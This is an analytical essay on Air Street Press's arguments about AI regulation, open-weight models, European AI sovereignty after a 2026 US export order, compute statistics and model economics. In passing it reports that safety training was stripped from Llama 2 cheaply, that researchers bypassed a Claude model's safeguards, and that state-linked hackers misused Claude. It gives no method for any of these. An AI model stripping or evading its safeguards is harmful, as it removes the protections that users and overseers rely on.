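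The firm also proposed a rough test of the capture theory. Air Street Press' *Vibe shifts* (January 2025) argued that if safety were a ploy, big technology companies would have supported SB-1047, but they had opposed it or tried to weaken it. The theory looks stronger by that test now, because the four biggest labs have endorsed slower development, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams that certification would require, while start-ups and open-source developers do not. But Amodei's plan would also make his own company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next, which is some evidence against the theory.

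### The case for open models

*The Case for Open Source AI*, an essay Air Street published in early 2024, argued that AI had advanced because researchers shared their papers, code and trained models, and that start-ups needed this sharing to continue. A company that rents a closed model depends on a supplier who can change the terms at any time. Air Street knew of start-ups whose products regularly broke after the supplier's updates. With an open-weight model, a company can keep the version it has tested and adapt it.

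The firm also argued that openness makes AI safer, because outside researchers can examine a model and find its faults. It said that anyone who wants to restrict open models should have to prove the models are dangerous. It had not seen proof that "compressing publicly available human knowledge" was a special danger, and it cited a RAND study that found language models no better than search engines for planning a biological attack.

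The essay warned that if only a few companies controlled the best models, they could charge start-ups whatever they liked and use safety as the excuse. This is very close to the capture argument that the firm told others to abandon a few months later.

By that summer, the firm had become more doubtful about the economics. Air Street Press' *The cathedral and the bazaar* takes its title from a 1997 essay by the programmer Eric Raymond, who contrasted software built by a closed group (the cathedral) with software that anyone can help to improve (the bazaar). Air Street argued that Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, was built like a cathedral, although anyone could enter for free. Outsiders could fine-tune the models, but Air Street said this was often just "the right to repaint the cathedral door". They could not propose changes to the weights as they could to open-source code, and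 Meta did not share its training data.

In Meta's *Open Source AI is the Path Forward* (2024), Mark Zuckerberg compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system. He said Meta could afford to give its models away because it did not sell access to them. Air Street saw a weakness in relying on Meta, because users had no contract and no say in what it released next. The firm expected most large companies to prefer a closed model with a contract, and the market to look more like Windows than Linux. It thought open weights would still help researchers and start-ups, and would limit what closed suppliers could charge.

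The warning about Meta was a good one. An interviewer for Turing Post later said that Zuckerberg had "backed off with Llama" and that Chinese labs were the ones releasing open models quickly. By 2026, Air Street was describing open models as Chinese or behind the frontier.

In Air Street Press' *Percy Liang on truly open AI*, the Stanford computer scientist argues that a model is open source only if developers release its weights along with full information about its data and the code that processed it. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell whether a model solved a test or had seen the answers in training. Liang and his co-authors looked at 30 language models and found that only nine came with enough information to check this. He hopes many organisations will build models together, as they did with Linux. The firm had thought this too expensive under current conditions. *If open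 source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) proposes public infrastructure and institutions to help with the cost.

Liang also says there is no trade-off between openness and safety, because researchers need access to weights and testers routinely get past the controls on closed models within hours. He co-founded Together AI, a cloud company for open models, as the Press discloses in its introduction. Air Street had a smaller interest of its own in 2024. It had already backed Poolside but didn't invest in Black Forest Labs until 2025. Cheap open models would also have helped many of its other companies. Self-interest doesn't easily explain *The cathedral and the bazaar*, though, because it said that much of the money going into open foundation models was wasted.

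The safety argument has held up less well than the commercial one. Models can now do more than compress what people already know. VandeHei and Allen reported that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards, although the attack needs impractical amounts of computing power. Those models are closed, but if a later open model had similar abilities, no company could monitor how people used it. In 2023, researchers stripped the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200. The same year, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found offenders using open image models on their own computers to make child sexual abuse imagery.

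Closed models can be misused too. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. But Anthropic could detect the hackers and ban their accounts, which no developer can do once someone has downloaded the weights. Air Street's essays hardly discuss this difference, though it is the best argument for treating the release of a very capable open model as a separate decision.

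### Biology, copyright and extinction

Air Street Press' *Bio-defense(less)?*, from late 2024, argued that chatbots were the wrong biological risk to worry about. The firm was more concerned about biological design tools, which train on biological data and help design proteins or other agents. Rules based on computing power may miss these tools because they can be small. The largest version of one protein model, with 98 billion parameters, only slightly outperformed a 650-million-parameter predecessor on some tasks. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* adds that testing these tools is harder, because designing a new virus to see whether it works would be dangerous. Peppin et al. (2025) reviewed the research and found no immediate risk from either kind of system, but judged the evidence immature. The firm's confidence about chatbots now looks too strong. It had asked for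 evidence that they could help someone solve problems in the laboratory. In the Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on written questions about such problems, though answering questions is easier than doing the work. Air Street also has an interest here. The essay opposes slowing AI-based biology, praises the gene editors of the firm's portfolio company Profluent and invites biodefence start-ups to get in touch.

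On copyright, the firm wanted AI companies to compromise. Air Street Press' *Copyright is the wrong hill to die on*, from summer 2024, predicted that courts or politicians would force AI companies to settle with writers and musicians, and that the companies would get better terms by negotiating before they lost a case. The essay opens with record labels' lawsuits against the music generators Suno and Udio. Universal later settled with Udio and licensed its music to the company, according to Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026), much as the firm had recommended. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion, as Michigan Public's *Anthropic settles with authors in first-of-its-kind AI copyright infringement lawsuit* (2025) reported, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026. The firm had also thought the industry could well lose in court, but AI companies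 won two important rulings in June 2025, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2025). The judge in Anthropic's case held that training on the books was fair use, and Bloomberg Government's *An Anthropic Deal Won't Jeopardize the Affordable AI Future* explains that the settlement was about how the company had acquired them, including by downloading pirated copies. Authors and news publishers were still suing OpenAI and Microsoft in November 2026, so the broader legal question is unresolved.

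*Vibe shifts* asks in its full title whether AI is still an existential risk, but it mostly explains why people had stopped talking about that risk. Governments had set up safety institutes, which gave campaigners part of what they wanted. Many predictions of dangerous abilities had not come true, and AI agents were still too unreliable for the most sophisticated misuse. Companies also needed revenue and did not want to seem opposed to American progress as Donald Trump returned to office. These are plausible reasons for the change in mood, but only the points about what models could do help in judging the size of the risk, and they describe the models of 2024.

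The mood had reversed by September 2026. According to Fortune (2026), a warning from Jacob Coxon passed 100 million views within days. A nearly identical post by Jan Leike, when he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, got 6.1 million. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

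## Can Europe have AI of its own, and what do the compute figures show?

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models Anthropic had released three days earlier. Benaich spoke to a gathering of AI lab leaders soon afterwards and expanded his remarks into the Air Street Press essay *Europe cannot rent its way to AI sovereignty*.

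### The case for a European model

Benaich notes that a handful of American companies, subject to American law, build the most capable models. A European hospital, bank or defence ministry that rents one can therefore lose access as soon as Washington issues an order. He thinks the debate about AI risk has concentrated on whether a system might escape human control and neglected who controls access to it. He rejects open-weight models as a solution, partly because relying on Chinese ones would be a "thornier" dependency.

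He then argues that Europe has little time, because AI systems are starting to improve themselves, which increases the leaders' advantage every month, and because AI is becoming an input to every other industry. He accepts that Europe cannot match American spending. He wants a credible model on European soil, good enough that losing access to American models would be "survivable rather than catastrophic". A government with that fallback could bargain for access instead of pleading for it, so he calls the goal "leverage" rather than parity.

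The cut-off did less damage than the essay suggests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable and Mythos for everyone, including Americans. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's older models stayed available, and few hospitals or banks can have come to depend on a three-day-old model. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Mythos returned first to a group of American organisations, while Anthropic was still working with the government on access for foreign partners.

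Benaich published before Anthropic's models came back online, and their return weakens his example more than his argument. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release. That may make another sudden ban less likely, but it also gives the US government more say over what Europeans can use.

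The argument is weakest where it moves from self-improving AI to the conclusion that a merely credible model would be enough. If the gap widens every month, a fallback that is good enough this year may be of little use in three years. Mistral, which trains its own models in France, is arguably already a candidate if second-best is enough. The essay doesn't mention Mistral or explain how far behind the leading models a credible one could be.

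Benaich's remedies are mostly familiar. He wants governments to be demanding early customers and universities to make spinouts easier, as he had argued for years. He also wants European companies to own their models and compute "where it counts", instead of building thin products on American ones. He cites as a precedent the British financial regulator's 2016 sandbox, which let start-ups test products on real customers under supervision. He says the culture it signalled helped make London a centre for financial technology, and names Revolut, Wise and Monzo, but all three companies existed before the sandbox opened. The sandbox also solved a licensing problem, whereas a company training a large model mostly lacks money and chips, and the essay gives no budget for either.

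### What he thought a year earlier

In June 2025 Benaich was much less keen on national models. *‘Sovereign AI’ is political branding* (Benaich, 2025) described a "sovereign AI paradox": the harder countries push for independence, the more dependent they become. The United Arab Emirates was spending $20 billion on a project with OpenAI that it presented as sovereign, although the project relied on American chips, software and infrastructure.

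The paradox arises when a government that wants its own model buys foreign chips, foreign tools for filtering and tuning, and data labelled abroad. Rivals overtake the model within months, as China's DeepSeek overtook Mistral, but the country remains tied to its suppliers. Benaich wanted governments to spend instead on expert data, security, open-source engineering tools and "good enough" alternatives to Nvidia's chips.

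In both articles he argues for bargaining power and does not expect self-sufficiency. But he changed his mind about models. In 2025 he wrote that leverage lay "not in model authorship", while in 2026 he wanted a European model because it would provide leverage. The cut-off was a good reason to reconsider. In 2025 he had described countries as dependent because they were bound to foreign suppliers, not because those suppliers denied them access. A year later a government did deny them access. The new essay would have been stronger if he had explained this.

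A European model trained on American chips fails the test Benaich set in 2025. He wrote that a lab could keep its weights in a French data centre and still have only an "illusion of control", because the hardware and software were American. Mistral's technology chief, Timothée Lacroix, conceded the point about hardware in an interview that appears in QOSHE's *‘Getting control where we can’* (2026), saying "Today, there is no equivalent in Europe".

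The same model could pass the 2026 test for a while. A rented model stops when the supplier closes the account, but chips in a French building should keep working after an export ban, and so should the model running on them. The owner would lose access to new chips, spare parts and probably software updates, so the model would fall further behind while it kept running, perhaps for years. Benaich may be more pessimistic. According to TBPN Digest's *Nathan Benaich on the State of AI* (2025), a summary of an interview that October, he argued that vendors can effectively switch off systems they have sold abroad. If he is right, owning the model would not make a cut-off survivable.

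### Other answers for Europe

In *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*, Garicano and Grimm think Europe can accept depending on American AI. They believe the Trump administration wanted to shut Fable down for everyone and used export controls because they were the easiest tool, so they expect later restrictions to be narrower. Europeans have relied on American software for twenty years and done fairly well out of it. Poorer economies have usually caught up by adopting foreign technology, as South Korea and Taiwan did, rather than trying to replace it. Heavy European use would also give American companies a reason to lobby against restrictions.

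Garicano and Grimm doubt that industrial policy could produce a competitive model. Meta will spend $125 billion on chips in 2026, more than Germany spends on defence, and is still behind. A slightly better model can win a lawsuit or a financial trade, so customers pay for the best one and the runner-up earns almost nothing. Mistral's reported revenue was less than 1% of Anthropic's. They would rather national governments cut electricity costs and loosened planning rules. They accept that European companies could catch up if progress at the frontier slowed.

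This is a serious objection to a European model as a business, but a weaker one to a fallback that governments fund as insurance, which doesn't have to make a profit. The claim that customers protect themselves by spending more is also less convincing after June, when Anthropic's interest in keeping its foreign users did not prevent the order.

Kaltheuner and Saari (2026), in *What Europe's AI Market Actually Looks Like*, argue that Europe depends on American companies for much more than models. Their series began a week before the cut-off. Lovable, a Swedish company whose software writes code, builds on Anthropic's models and now competes with Anthropic. The German translation company DeepL trains its own models on European machines. But Kaltheuner told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?*, that DeepL still signed with Amazon's cloud business because that was the best way to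 serve customers worldwide. Subsidising compute or encouraging companies to use more AI can therefore send more money to American suppliers. Benaich makes the same complaint about renting, but DeepL is a harder case for him because it built its own models and still turned to an American host.

Kaltheuner and Saari also blame venture capital, whose timelines reward "fast exits over long-term independence". This criticism applies to Air Street, because the fund must eventually sell its holdings and American companies are often the richest buyers. Benaich regrets that DeepMind's founders sold to Google in 2014, but he does not discuss what should happen when an American company makes the best offer for a European AI company.

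*Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario by eight researchers, investors and policy specialists, takes the opposite view from Garicano and Grimm, warning that Europe faces economic and political irrelevance unless it competes at the frontier. The scenario, published days before the cut-off, has America restricting access in 2029. Its main recommendation is that Europe's data centres should host about 15% of the world's compute by 2031, even if American companies build much of it. Maximilian Negele, one of the eight, told Jahangir that Europe could then threaten to shut those machines down if Washington withdrew its models.

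Kaltheuner replied that 15% would require as much extra electricity as Germany used in 2024, an average of more than 50 gigawatts. She also pointed out that the scenario assumes larger models will keep improving, rivals cannot catch up and most of the profit will go to the leader. If cheap models became interchangeable, Europe would have spent an enormous amount on the wrong thing. Another problem with the threat is that many of the customers Europe would disconnect could be European.

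Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, guesses that a true frontier effort would cost $500 billion over four years. That would pay for about 3 million of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips, more than 200 times as many as Mistral planned for its site near Paris. No single country could afford it, so he proposes a coalition of the EU, Canada and Australia. He offers the plan as either a serious proposal or proof that nobody will do it. Benaich's fallback should be cheaper, but without a performance target nobody can tell by how much.

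Leicht's coalition would also buy much of the existing industry for about $25 billion. He names Black Forest Labs and ElevenLabs among the companies whose teams it might absorb. Air Street owns part of Black Forest Labs, and Benaich lists ElevenLabs among his investments outside the funds. Benaich has not endorsed the plan, but it shows how a push for home-grown AI could create a buyer for his shares. Black Forest Labs, which is German, would gain most directly if European customers preferred local suppliers. Poolside could gain too, if they counted it as European. Neither makes the sort of general language model a hospital or ministry would want as a fallback for Claude, so the benefit from the essay's own proposal is less direct. Benaich tells readers he is an investor but names no holdings.

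### What the Compute Index counts

Much of the argument about Europe depends on how far behind it is in computing power. The figures below come from Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), which covers installed chips and contracts up to 1 July. Air Street produces the index with Zeta Alpha, a company that analyses research papers.

| Measure | 2026 figures | Main limitation |
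|---|---|---|
| Mentions of chips in open AI papers | 49,339 projected for the year, 44,715 of them Nvidia | Counts papers, however many chips each used |
| Nvidia data-centre chips by owner | 460,904 Hopper and 100,128 Grace-Blackwell deployed | Private fleets are estimates |
| Power that AI labs have contracted | OpenAI 26 GW, Anthropic 6 GW | Much of it does not exist yet |

Nvidia accounts for about 91% of the mentions. This isn't a market share, because a student who runs a small experiment on one gaming card adds as much to the count as a team that uses 10,000 data-centre chips. The RTX 4090, a gaming card, gets 6,557 mentions, and Apple's chips get 998, about twice as many as AMD's. Mentions of TPUs, the chips Google makes and trains its own models on, fell by 7%. The largest labs publish less of their best work, and researchers who rent a model over the internet often cannot say which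 chip it ran on.

Research papers contain 15,327 mentions of Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, and 9,823 of the newer H100 and H200. Among the installed systems in the index, however, chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, outnumber A100s by eleven to one. The two counts differ because papers describe hardware that researchers could get a year or more ago.

A better estimate of market share would add up the computing capacity of every maker's chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains one way to do this, using rated speeds to convert each chip into an equivalent number of H100s. daily.dev's *Stanford's AI Index for 2026 shows the state of AI* puts Nvidia's share of total capacity at over 60%, which still leaves its rivals with several times the share that the papers would suggest.

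The count of installed chips is closer to what a government needs to know, but it can be far off. In July the index listed under 5% of Grace-Blackwell chips as deployed and about 80% as only announced. It listed Colossus 2, the newer of xAI's two clusters in Memphis, with roughly 110,000 chips still being installed. State of AI Report's *Compute Index Sources*, updated in October, cites a company prospectus from 12 June that had already reported 220,000 online. Correcting that one entry would have raised the deployed share to about 15%. The July post described Mistral's 13,800 chips as going live, but the October list returned them to "installing" because nobody had confirmed that they were running.

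Contracted power is the least certain of the three. By October, the deals listed in the State of AI Report's *Compute Index* came to nearly 29 GW for OpenAI and about 13 GW for Anthropic. Part of Anthropic's increase came from including up to 5 GW from Amazon. Most of the numbers are upper limits, and OpenAI's 10 GW from Nvidia comes from a letter of intent.

The July post, like Air Street Press's November reading guide, treats the three measures separately. A company that has ordered chips may not have a working cluster, and a working cluster may have no spare capacity. A power contract doesn't show whether anyone has used the power to train a model.

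Benaich wrote in the sovereignty essay in June that Colossus ran more than half a million GPUs. He was slightly early, since the October source list gives 230,000 for Colossus 1, and adding the 220,000 in the prospectus makes 450,000. By late September Elon Musk was reporting 550,000 at Colossus 2 alone. Benaich was right that Europe had nothing similar. Germany's JUPITER, the largest operating European machine in the index, has 23,536 chips. His estimate that American technology companies spend $450 billion a year on AI infrastructure is plausible and may be low. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were planning roughly $650 billion of capital spending for 2026, though not all of it was for AI.

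Europe would need far more chips than it has to train a strong model, but chips alone would not be enough. The owner of Colossus has the biggest cluster in the index, yet it has leased much of it, Colossus 1, to Anthropic, a rival with better models.

### Did the best models become expensive?

Air Street had been sceptical about the business of building large models since 2024. Its essay *Alchemy is all you need*, published in April of that year, compared model developers to airlines, which spend heavily on equipment and then compete on price. Developers were worse off in one respect, because an airline can fly a plane for decades while a model can lose most of its value within months. Customers could also switch models easily. The firm put Anthropic's gross margin at 50–55% before training costs, compared with 77% for typical cloud software.

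It therefore expected the market to split, with a few rich customers paying full price for closed frontier models and most others using small, cheap and often open ones. Hosting the 180-billion-parameter version of the open model Falcon cost about $33 an hour, while the 7-billion version cost $1.20.

Air Street Press' *Chips all the way down* argued that if small models came to dominate, buyers would care more about price and Nvidia would face stronger competition, especially on laptops and phones. The essay also called Nvidia's idea that every country needs its own language model "eccentric", and predicted "poor public imitations" of what private companies could build. A state that buys from private developers, as Benaich now proposes, could avoid producing such imitations.

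Air Street Press' *Alchemy doesn’t scale* answered readers who thought general intelligence would make these worries obsolete. The firm argued that even a brilliant general model would be too expensive for routine work, and that shortages of chips, electrical equipment and grid connections would limit how many people could use it. In a separate essay on energy, which it summarised at the end of 2024, the firm favoured nuclear power but thought countries were building it too slowly.

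By 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5 cost about 88% less per token (a short piece of text, the usual unit for charging) than Claude Opus 4.5, according to Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar*. But the better models had not become more expensive per token. Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens for its top model in March 2024 and $5 for Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Fable fits the forecast better, because after 7 July subscribers on Anthropic's main plans had to buy usage credits to keep using it. An expert in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* described Anthropic making a smaller, cheaper model the default.

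The firm was right that computing power would be scarce, but it misjudged demand. Its first essay described companies buying chips and struggling to find a use for them. Albergotti (2026) reported in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* that by April 2026 frontier labs were worried they had bought too little computing power. By May, investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion. Eiso Kant of Poolside told Benaich in 2024 that the poor margins were a temporary effect of competition, and his view looks closer to the truth than the firm's, at least on revenue. Cheap models are plentiful, as the firm predicted, but customers have been far more willing to pay for the best ones than it expected.

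The 2024 scepticism makes a European fallback easier to defend on technical grounds. If most work does not need a frontier model, a hospital could keep sorting scans with a weaker one during a cut-off. In *EU’s AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, Barczentewicz recommends using smaller models wherever they are efficient, while making America depend on Europe in other ways. A weaker model would not protect a defence ministry that needed the strongest one to find flaws in its software before an attacker did.

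The same scepticism makes the fallback harder to finance. Air Street doubted that even the leading developers could make money, and a European company with a weaker model would find it harder still. Benaich wants the state to be an early customer, which would help, but in normal times a hospital with a choice would probably still use the better American model. Governments would have to pay for the European model while most people weren't using it, and Benaich doesn't ask them to commit to that in his essay.
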